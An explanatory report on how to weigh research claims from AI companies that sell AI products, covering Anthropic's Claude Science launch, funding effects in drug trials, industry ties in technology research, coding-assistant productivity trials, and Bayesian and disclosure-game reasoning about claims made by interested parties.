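# How to judge research claims from AI companies that also sell AI

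## Why AI companies publish science, and what one of their claims contains

Several companies that build large AI models also publish scientific research. Some of it is about the models themselves, and a growing share is work in biology, mathematics and other fields that the models did or helped people do. A university chemist who reports a new compound may gain a grant or a promotion, but she rarely sells the instrument she used to find it. When an AI company correctly reports that its model designed a protein, it adds to scientific knowledge and also gives drug companies a new reason to buy access to the model.

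A commercial lab is a research group inside a company that sells, or plans to sell, products based on the technology the group studies. Drug and chemical companies have run such labs for generations, and scholars have long puzzled over why these companies publish their results, since competitors can use them.

### What a company gains by publishing

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and sorts the explanations into five groups: access to other people's knowledge (discussed in 35.4% of the studies), hiring and keeping researchers (33.5%), reputation (26.8%), patent strategy (20.7%) and help with selling products (17.1%). These figures measure how often scholars discuss a motive, not how much the motive matters inside a firm. The single-industry studies also lean towards research-heavy industries such as pharmaceuticals and chemicals. For an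 AI company, the list is therefore only a guide to which motives to look for.

The first reason companies publish is to gain knowledge. Scientists share data and unpublished findings with people they expect to share back, and they may exclude a company whose staff never publish. A paper can also interest outsiders in a problem the company has, so that they work on it at their own expense.

Recruits also care about publishing, enough to accept lower pay for it. Rotolo and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Stern of postdoctoral biologists looking for jobs, in which the more science-minded firms offered lower wages. According to later work by Sauermann and Roach, a firm that restricts publishing will probably have to pay its researchers extra.

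A company sometimes publishes a finding to keep a rival from patenting it, since nobody can patent what is already public. In 1994 the drug maker Merck released data on human gene sequences for about this reason, which kept others from patenting genes that Merck would need for its later work on heart disease and cholesterol.

Investors and customers can't see inside a company's laboratory, but they can read its papers. If a good journal has accepted a paper, they also know that independent scientists have reviewed the work. Several studies in the review found that companies that publish more also have higher market values, but this correlation doesn't show whether publishing raises a company's value or stronger companies simply publish more. Publishing can also support an application to a regulator. Governments are still writing the rules for AI, and officials probably listen more readily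 to a company whose research they already know, but that is a guess based on older industries.

Much of this depends on outside scientists. A company that posts a result on its own website gets attention even though no outside scientist has certified the result, and a hurried reader may not notice.

### Research and sales in one firm

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought research and sales together in biology within about a year. It entered the field in October 2025 with a product called Claude for Life Sciences. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) that he hoped researchers everywhere would come to do "a meaningful percentage" of their life-science work with Claude, as programmers already did with their coding.

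SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had opened wet labs (laboratories that handle chemicals and living material) for its own basic research. It had also bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-person startup, for roughly $400 million in stock.

The main product, Claude Science, followed on 30 June. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application that connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases, writes and runs the code for an analysis, and has a second AI agent check citations and calculations. It runs on the existing Claude models, and Anthropic offers it to paying subscribers. In one of the announcement's accounts from early users, Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist who studies brain tumours, reported that analyses took about a tenth of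 the time they had taken before. Anthropic adds that his group validated the results independently.

The boldest statement at the launch event came from Zubair Jandali, whose job is to bring Anthropic's health and life-science products to market. He said, "Claude can run the work" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful. Asked in effect whether AI would become a general scientific collaborator, he answered, "We don't know for sure", and called himself optimistic. A reader who saw only Jandali's statement would get a rather different idea of what the company believes than one who saw only Amodei's.

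Anthropic also announced that it would look for drugs for neglected diseases itself. Kauderer-Abrams gave a public-spirited reason, that the traditional industry leaves these diseases alone. Buntz also reports a compatible commercial reason: the programme would give Anthropic experience of drug development and credibility with the drug companies to which it sells Claude Science.

The same mixture appears in the research. Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that bind to chosen targets, and ran the models inside Claude Science, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them. The study is therefore both protein science, with independent laboratory measurements, and a demonstration of a product Anthropic sells. Anthropic's science page also lists findings from its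 biology laboratory, such as the structure of a large cell particle, near a link to the product.

Anthropic later told investors that it was working with nine of the ten largest drug companies, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). The claim appeared in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares. Anthropic also told investors that it had begun to make biological discoveries with Claude. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nobody can say how much of that sum the biology brought in, and it may be very little.

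Anthropic is one of several examples. OpenAI has built GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological reasoning whose early users include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. The startup Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars to build robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs, another startup, raised $300 million in its first round for the same purpose. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, welcomed the money and the engineering but observed that several of the best-funded efforts had so far released little peer-reviewed evidence.

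All these companies have a conflict of interest, meaning they gain if people believe the results they report. Having one does not imply wrongdoing, and a person with a conflict of interest may still be right. Partners and customers can have one too. Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company, has an endorsement on Anthropic's *Claude Science* sales page. Yet when Xaira's chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, shared a stage with Kauderer-Abrams in May, he told the audience he did not expect push-button drug design "anytime soon". A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, and researchers have measured how much funding shifts published results in medicine.

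### Where a claim appears, and who has checked it

The same finding may appear in half a dozen kinds of document, which go through very different checks before readers see them.

| Document | What it is | Who checks it before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A blog post, press release or social media post that presents a result to the public | The company's own staff |
| Technical report | A longer document with methods and data, which the company publishes itself | The company's own staff, and any outsiders it chooses to ask |
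| Preprint | A manuscript that its authors put on a public server before, or without, a journal's review | The server's moderators, who screen for subject and form and do not vouch for the result |
| Journal article | A paper that a scientific journal has accepted | An editor and outside specialists |
| System card | A document about a new model, in which its developer describes tests of its abilities and dangers | The developer, sometimes with outside testers to whom it has given access |
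| Securities filing | A document that the law requires of a company that sells shares to the public | The company's lawyers, its auditors (for the accounts) and the banks that handle the sale; the regulator's staff may review the disclosure |

Journals check papers through peer review. The editor sends the manuscript to specialists, usually two or three, who took no part in the work. They look for mistakes and gaps, ask for changes, and advise the editor whether to accept it. They seldom repeat the experiment, and they miss some mistakes. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point to invented citations in papers that leading venues had accepted. Peer review is still useful because the company does not choose the reviewers, and they can recommend rejecting the paper.

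It is easy to read too much into the securities filing because it looks like the most official of the six. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Telling anyone otherwise is a crime. The auditors examine the accounts but not the biology. The pressure on a company to be careful comes from investors, who can sue later over a statement that was materially false.

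That risk probably explains some of the wording. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the passage on biological discoveries, where Anthropic tells investors that it has found a "molecular machine" which "might have the potential" to become a new tool for biotechnology. Such a cautious phrase would be unlikely at a product launch. Hedging protects the reader, but it also protects the writer, because a claim hedged this heavily will hardly ever turn out false and commits the company to very little about what the discovery is worth.

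Small changes of wording between documents are also worth watching. Anthropic's June announcement described "every result" of Claude Science as reproducible, while the sales page makes the weaker promise "designed to be reproducible". In both places, "reproducible" means only that the application keeps the code and settings behind a figure so that a colleague can run them again. That is useful, but it falls well short of replication, in which other people obtain the result again, and rerunning the code will not expose an error in the original samples.

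### The five parts of a claim

An announcement usually makes five claims, though people tend to ask whether it is true as if it made only one. The claims are what the result is, that nobody had it before, who or what did the work, how far the result generalises beyond the cases tested, and how much it matters.

Suppose a company announces, "Our AI has discovered a new glue that sets under water and will transform ship repair." Its technical report gives the glue's strength on steel plates in seawater. To check that figure, somebody has to mix the glue again and pull the plates apart, preferably in another laboratory. If an outside laboratory does this and gets the same strength, the result is true.

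Pulling plates apart can't show whether the glue is new, though. Somebody has to search old papers and patents to check that. In this story, a librarian finds the same recipe in a 1994 patent, which makes the novelty claim false but doesn't change how well the glue holds.

According to the project's records, the model generated 400 recipes, a chemist rejected 388 of them on sight, and she changed the hardener in the one that worked. The model contributed, but "our AI has discovered" overstates its part. A better test would compare the chemist's success using the model with her success using her earlier methods.

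The tests used only clean steel plates in cold water, but real hulls have paint and barnacles on them. Nobody will know whether the glue works on those hulls until somebody tries it. The outside laboratory's confirmation does not help, because it used clean steel as well. Whether the glue will transform ship repair depends on what it costs, whether it lasts ten years, and whether welding is cheaper. No chemist has measured these things, but shipyards could in time.

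Other parts of the claim could have failed instead. The recipe might have been new and entirely the model's own, and the strength figure a measurement error. Because each part can be true or false separately, "the claim has been confirmed" can mislead readers into thinking all five parts were confirmed when only one was.

A claim based on a benchmark score can be divided in the same way, into a result and a claim about how far that result generalises. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In its *Claude for Life Sciences* announcement of October 2025, Anthropic reported that its model of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of understanding laboratory procedures. The human baseline was 0.79, and the previous model had scored 0.74. Anthropic offered these results as an example of the model becoming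 a better partner for researchers. That claim extends the results from answering questions about a procedure to helping somebody carry one out. It may well be true, but the score alone cannot establish it.

The same distinctions apply to real discoveries. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a published correction to a widely cited case of automated materials discovery. The original paper had described its compounds as novel. The correction narrowed this to novel to the platform that predicted them, a much weaker claim than new to science, and removed one compound because it had leaked from the training data. In another celebrated case, an AI system correctly worked out a biological mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published. The roadmap also covers AI-generated hypotheses that later passed laboratory tests, including small antibodies against the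 virus that causes COVID-19. Those results are solid, but people chose the problems and ran the physical experiments, so a headline that credits the whole discovery to the AI is still wrong.

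## How far funding and ownership shift published results

When a company pays for a study of its own product, the study is more likely to favour the product. Researchers call this the funding effect. They have measured it best in medicine, where most clinical trial reports name the funder and many trials address nearly the same question about similar drugs. Analysts can therefore group the trials by funder and compare how often each group favoured the product.

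### Drug trials

In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues. The review combined 75 earlier papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies did. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. So if 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company trials would. Sponsored studies also drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions agreed less often with their own results, which is a good reason to read a company's results table before its closing paragraph.

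These ratios compare how often studies had favorable findings, so they don't mean that company funding made a drug look 27% more effective. Nineteen of the papers compared the size of the benefit, but they reported it too differently for Lundh's team to combine the results. Only four papers covered side effects, too few for a firm conclusion.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), and in 85 of the 106 trials that also had other funders (80%).

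None of this proves bias on its own, because funders are not assigned to drugs at random. If companies pay for big trials only when early results look promising, their trials will succeed more often even if everyone reports honestly. A better test is to compare what a company told a regulator about a trial with what a journal later published about it.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues took files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and looked for each trial in the journals. The files include failed trials because a company seeking US approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug.

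The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of those, published 11 in a form that made them look successful, and published only 3 in a way that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published paper would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared successful. The FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published papers also made the drugs' benefit look 32% larger than it was in the full record, though even there the drugs did better than a placebo on average.

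Turner's group couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. Selective reporting, or publishing the successes and leaving out the rest, also happens when no company is involved. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites 238 psychiatric trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, of which 86% of the positive ones were published but only 53% of the negative ones. So some of the antidepressant gap probably comes from a general preference for positive results.

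The gap has since narrowed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials honestly, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the benefit half as much. In the meantime, journals had begun to demand that researchers register a trial before starting it, and Congress had required registration by law. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, though they say lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own.

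### How the effect arises without fraud

A company can bias the published record even when every number in it is correct. Lundh and colleagues list several ways a sponsor can do this, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017): through how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, analyses the data, chooses what to report, and words the conclusion. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe similar practices at technology companies.

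Funding and ownership first affect which questions get studied. Meta, which owns Facebook, has published work finding that Facebook helps people grieve, gets them to vote and improves their well-being. These findings may all be true, but a reader who sees only those papers gets a lopsided picture because Meta didn't put equal effort into publishing on the harms.

The comparator, which is what the study tests the product against, matters as much. A drug that works better than a placebo may still work worse than the drug doctors already prescribe. Similarly, the seller of a coding assistant can compare it with a rival's assistant or with no assistant, and will usually know which comparison will make it look better.

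The choice of outcome can also affect the result. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether notes written by users slow the spread of false posts. They found a meaningful drop in sharing after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so a measure of total sharing would have shown a much smaller drop.

The statistical standard can shift too. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta accepted 0.1 in a study of benefits to well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and counted the result as not significant. The correction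 is good practice, but it is a problem to use a stricter standard for possible harms than for benefits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these few cases to support an argument, so the cases can't show how common the practice is.

Turner and colleagues found an example of selective reporting in their newer group of drugs. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had failed. The published paper pooled them and used a method other than the planned one to account for patients who had dropped out, and the pooled result was significant. The abstract included that result. The paper also reported the two failures, but not until the fifth page of the results.

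A company can shift published results without interfering in any study, by choosing which scientists to fund. If it funds only people whose methods already tend to give results it likes, the literature will move in its favor even if each of them works honestly.

Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller effects than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on cholesterol drugs and found that the independent studies reported larger benefits. A plausible reason is that a company that overestimates a drug at this stage risks a failed human trial later. The sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28, although with so few studies that difference could be due to chance.

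### Company ties in research on technology

Research on technology has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so most studies of that research have instead counted ties between scientists and companies. These counts show how many papers might be biased but reveal little about how biased any of them is.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. They found such a tie in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have discovered one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

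The papers' editors and reviewers often had ties as well. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that academics edited, and about 30% of the publicly named reviewers had recent ties. None of these ties appeared in print.

The most common tie was a past collaboration with a company's employee, which many scientists would hardly consider a conflict. But when the team checked editors' CVs, its search of public records turned out to have found only 14% of the years of company funding listed there. The team withheld its data because readers could identify individuals from it, so outsiders can't easily repeat the count. Team members also disclose some ties of their own, including Microsoft funding for a centre where two of them work.

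In the study, papers with company ties were unusually common in research on users who share false stories and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. Companies may prefer questions about their users' behaviour, or they may fund people who already had those interests. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

Language technology, the field that produced chatbots, is closer to the subject of this report. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company, rising to more than one in three in 2024. Readers can see these ties because the papers name the authors' employers. They may not see grants, consulting fees or shareholdings, because the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, did not require authors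 to declare them. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a box for such declarations to the submission form.

The industry-funded share of AI research rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which also finds that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. But papers with industry ties aren't always less open. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of AI in science, found no link between industry involvement and openness in its full sample, and a small negative link only among papers with complete records of their authors' countries. Missing funding disclosures can also have innocent causes. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026) mentions that some funders, particularly military ones, forbid researchers to name them, and that volunteers do some of the work unpaid.

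### Coding assistants, timed by the seller and by others

Both a seller and an outside group have run randomised trials of one kind of AI product, the coding assistant. GitHub, a Microsoft company, sells one called Copilot. In 2022 its researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot finished about 55% faster, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. People repeat the 55% figure more often than the interval, and *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that figure to be the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it collected.

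METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and sells no coding tools, ran a trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

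| Trial | Developers | Work | Measured effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2022 | 95, of mixed experience | One small web server, about two hours | 55% faster |
| Field trial in three organisations, 2024 | 4,867 | Ordinary work over several weeks | 26% more tasks a week |
| METR, early 2025 | 16, all experienced | Real tasks in large projects they knew well | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | Real tasks in their own projects | 18% less time |
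| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 47 | Real tasks in a wider range of projects | 4% less time |

Funding may not explain the gap between GitHub's result and METR's, because the two studies differed in almost every other way too. GitHub's developers wrote a textbook exercise from scratch, and Becker and colleagues note that an AI model has probably seen many similar programs in its training data. METR's developers were changing projects that averaged more than a million lines, which they knew far better than any model did. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the projects and the projects' size both contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying their result to small new projects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) similarly lists the type of task, the age of the code and the developer's experience as explanations.

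GitHub also tested a model about two generations older than the ones in METR's trial. The newer models should have helped METR's developers, so they can't explain why those developers did worse. No study in Michels and colleagues' collection changed the model while keeping the developers and tasks the same, and without such a study nobody can say how much of the gap is due to funding. GitHub's commercial interest may have mattered most in its choice of task, since a short, self-contained exercise suits both a clean experiment and the product.

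In a follow-up study, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers, using late-2025 tools, took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the figure was 4% less, and that interval also included zero. METR thinks the real gain was larger. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty by hand.

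METR therefore calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), uses the data METR published to estimate a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most. Both METR experiments used tools from 2025, so neither measures the effect of the tools on sale now.

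Independent authors also make mistakes. The follow-up changed the original group's estimate from 19% more time to 18% less, but Michels and colleagues describe the estimate as "essentially unchanged". They seem to have missed a minus sign, and the mistake counts against the companies.

How researchers measure may matter as much as who pays them, because self-reports can be badly wrong even when the person asking has nothing to sell. According to Michels and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal study that AI had made them 50% more productive. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the developers who had felt faster but, when timed, had not been.

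Some companies benefit when research finds fault with AI. CodeRabbit, which sells a code-review service, examined 470 sets of proposed changes to open-source software and found 1.7 times as many problems in those written partly by AI. Such problems give people a reason to buy its service. The finding may be right, but it deserves the same scrutiny as GitHub's.

### Are company studies simply better?

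Companies can reasonably reply that they have the money for larger studies and better equipment, so perhaps their results look good because they did the work well.

The reply is partly true, because company-sponsored studies in Cochrane's review more often had adequate blinding, meaning that patients or doctors didn't know who was getting the drug. The review found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups. Good blinding should make it harder to favour a product, yet these studies still favoured the sponsor's product more often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual quality checks miss whatever causes the bias. That makes sense if much of the bias comes from the choice of question and comparison treatment, because a sponsor can choose ones that suit its product and still run the trial well.

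A larger study doesn't solve the problem either. It reduces the error due to chance but not errors in the design. The newer antidepressant trials were typically three times as large as the older ones, yet more than half of the unsuccessful newer trials still went unpublished or appeared as successes. Among the coding trials, the study of 4,867 developers is far more informative about ordinary work than GitHub's study of 95, and its gain was about half as large. But it counted finished tasks, and Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

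The better argument for company research is that companies have access that outsiders lack. Only a social media company can run an experiment across its whole platform, and an AI company can study models that nobody outside has seen. Readers who ignore company papers would miss evidence that no university could produce.

Companies also publish unwelcome results. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior engineers who were learning a new programming library. According to Michels and colleagues, those with AI help finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of their understanding. Publishing this result suggests that Anthropic doesn't release research only to advertise its products, but one paper doesn't show whether the company has withheld other unwelcome results.

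### From drugs to AI

The figure of 1.27 from medicine should not be applied to AI. It is an average over thousands of trials, with independent trials of similar products for comparison, and nobody has assembled anything like that for AI. The studies of technology research count industry ties and research topics, and the coding trials are too few and too different from one another to produce a similar average. Deciding how much to discount a particular claim takes a different calculation, which needs more information than the funder's name.

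The ways of biasing a result carry over from drug research much better, and some of them are easier in AI. A drug company that wants to repeat a failed trial must recruit hundreds of patients and wait. An AI company can often rerun a test overnight, or test many versions of a model privately before one appears on a public leaderboard. The FDA sees the plan for a drug trial before it starts, so a company can't easily hide the trial or switch its main outcome afterwards. No regulator keeps a comparable record of the experiments an AI company has begun.

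AI companies can also have more control over their published results than drug companies do. The sponsor of a drug trial usually has to get its paper past a journal's editor and reviewers. When an AI company announces a result on its own website, it may have built the model, designed the test, paid for it, written the report and decided to publish. The research behind Cochrane's numbers had more outside checks than such an announcement.

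In other respects, claims about AI are easier to check than claims about medicine. Anyone with access to a public model can put the same questions to it again, which is much faster than repeating a large drug trial. A program can also verify a proof line by line, and a proof that passes is correct no matter who paid for the computing, although the company still chose which problems to announce.

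## How much an interested party's word is worth as evidence

How much to believe a company's claim depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how likely the company would have been to announce it if it were false. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two.

### One success, or one success in twenty

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. After a report arrives,

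new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the report was just as likely whether the claim is true or false, so the report shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Suppose a company says its model can predict which patients will respond to a drug, and a reader gives this a 10% chance before seeing any evidence. The company runs a study that will succeed 80% of the time if the claim is true (its power) and 5% of the time if the claim is false (its false positive rate). The likelihood ratio of a success is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. A success therefore raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a probability of 64%.

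Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 are true, and 80 of those pass the study. The other 900 are false, and 45 of those pass too. So 80 of the 125 claims that pass, or 64%, are true.

Now suppose the company ran the study 20 times and would have announced only a success. The reader hears only that a study succeeded. If the claim is true, at least one success in 20 is almost certain. If it is false, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. (The match with the earlier 64% is a coincidence.) The likelihood ratio is now 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, and the reader's belief rises from 10% to only 15%.

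| Studies the company ran | Chance of at least one success if the claim is false | Belief after hearing of a success, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 10% | 52% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

Twenty ways of analysing one set of data can do similar damage, though usually less, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

Readers seldom know how many studies a company ran. For a reader who initially thinks one study and 20 are equally likely, the chance that the announced claim is true is 22%, not the midpoint between 64% and 15%, which is about 40%. A company that runs 20 studies is much more likely to have something to announce, so the announcement is evidence that it ran many.

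All of this assumes that the 20 studies tested the same claim. If a model instead proposes 20 different drug molecules, each with a 10% chance of working, and the company tests each one once, then on average 2 work and 1.6 of those pass, while 18 don't work and 0.9 of those pass anyway. A molecule that passes has a 64% chance of working, however many failures the company leaves out. But leaving them out would mislead readers about a different claim, which is how often the model succeeds.

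Hidden attempts also matter much less when a test is very hard to pass by luck. With a false positive rate of one in a million, 20 hidden attempts would still leave belief in the result above 99.9%. Checking a proof by machine is such a test, so nobody needs to ask how many failed proofs came before it.

A company's commercial interest matters because it may raise the chance that the report would have appeared even if the claim were false. Funding effects measured in medicine suggest that it does, though they don't provide a figure for AI. An outside laboratory that would publish its result either way doesn't have this problem. If it ran the same study once and succeeded, a reader who had given the claim a 15% chance of being true should raise that to 73%.

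### Cheap talk

The company in this example hid its failures but told the truth about its success. If it would have announced a success even after failing, the announcement would have been equally likely whether it succeeded or failed, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such talk when the speaker knows more and has slightly different goals.

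In a simple version of their model, a seller knows the quality of a product on a scale from 0 to 100, and the buyer knows only that every value is equally likely. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, but the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. The seller won't keep giving exact, honest numbers, because if the buyer believed them, the seller would add 10. A buyer who expected this would subtract 10, and the seller would then add more.

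The buyer can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the seller says "low" for any quality below 30 and "high" for anything above it. The buyer estimates 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A seller whose product is exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Sellers below 30 do better with "low" and sellers above 30 do better with "high", so the buyer can believe either word. If the seller wanted an estimate 25 or more points too high, the buyer would learn nothing even from these two words.

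Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, in stable communication the speaker always reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the two extremes. The speaker can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the listener does no better than by ignoring the speaker.

AI companies and their customers are somewhere in between. A company wants people to think highly of its model, but a drug company that subscribes because of a false promise may not renew. A rough claim such as "better than our last model" is therefore some evidence, though a grander claim may be weaker evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*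 (2026), a lawsuit over OpenAI's marketing. A company with a somewhat worse model could have made the same claim, so it does little to help a buyer tell the two models apart.

### What silence reveals

Some statements are much harder to fake, such as an audited account or a score on a test that anybody can rerun. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a kind of model that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in separate papers in 1981. In their models a seller can withhold information but can't lie, and withholding turns out not to help the seller.

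Suppose many companies have taken the same test, every score from 0 to 100 is equally common, and anyone can verify a published score. If no company published, buyers would assume each had scored the average, 50. Every company that scored above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those companies had published, buyers would assume the silent ones had scored 25, so a company that scored 40 would gain by publishing too. This would continue until only the companies that scored zero had no reason to publish. Buyers should therefore assume the worst about a company that is silent about a fact it could easily supply.

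The same reasoning applies to the number of attempts. If the claim about patients were true, a company that ran 20 studies would expect about 16 to succeed. That result would persuade almost anyone, so the company would have good reason to publish the count. If a company mentions one success without saying how many studies it ran, readers have reason to suspect that a smaller share succeeded.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with an investor considering a new share offering. The company's officers present its accounts, an earnings forecast that their bankers have reviewed, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Auditors have examined the accounts, but the officers probably chose what to demonstrate, so an investor should ask which demonstrations they left out.

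The argument fails when buyers don't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose only half the companies have taken the test, and a company that hasn't taken it can't prove that. The silent group now includes untested companies, whose quality averages 50, so a company with a poor score can hide among them. A tested company publishes only if its score is above the silent group's average quality, which makes the cut-off 41 in this example. Buyers therefore estimate 41 for every silent company, far above zero. If nine companies in ten have taken the test, the cut-off falls to 24. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of low quality when nearly every company in the same position would have run the test.

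It also fails when disclosure itself harms the company. Suppose publishing a score harms a company as much as losing 10 points in buyers' estimate. Companies that score below 20 then stay silent, and buyers estimate their scores at 10. A company can have a legitimate reason not to disclose something. A training method may be a trade secret, and medical records can identify patients. Publishing the number of times a company ran a test does almost no such harm, so silence about that number is more suspicious than silence about a training method.

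The argument also depends on buyers noticing what is missing. Someone who reads an announcement quickly probably won't think about the number of attempts, so a company loses nothing with that reader by leaving it out.

### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for it. One common form is dismissing an argument because whoever made it stands to gain. A company might fairly object that considering its interests when judging its claims commits the same mistake.

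A party's interest in a claim doesn't matter when the reader can check the whole argument herself. If a rival finds an arithmetic error in a company's report, the sum is wrong whatever the rival's motive. The same goes for a company's proof, because the reader doesn't need to take the company's word for any step.

Most research claims also rest on things readers can't see. Readers can check the statistics in a report, but they have only the company's word that its staff didn't run 19 other studies or exclude patients with inconvenient results. How likely the company is to lie about this depends partly on what it stands to gain. It is therefore not a fallacy to consider who collected the data, and a reader can do so while still judging the paper's argument on its merits.

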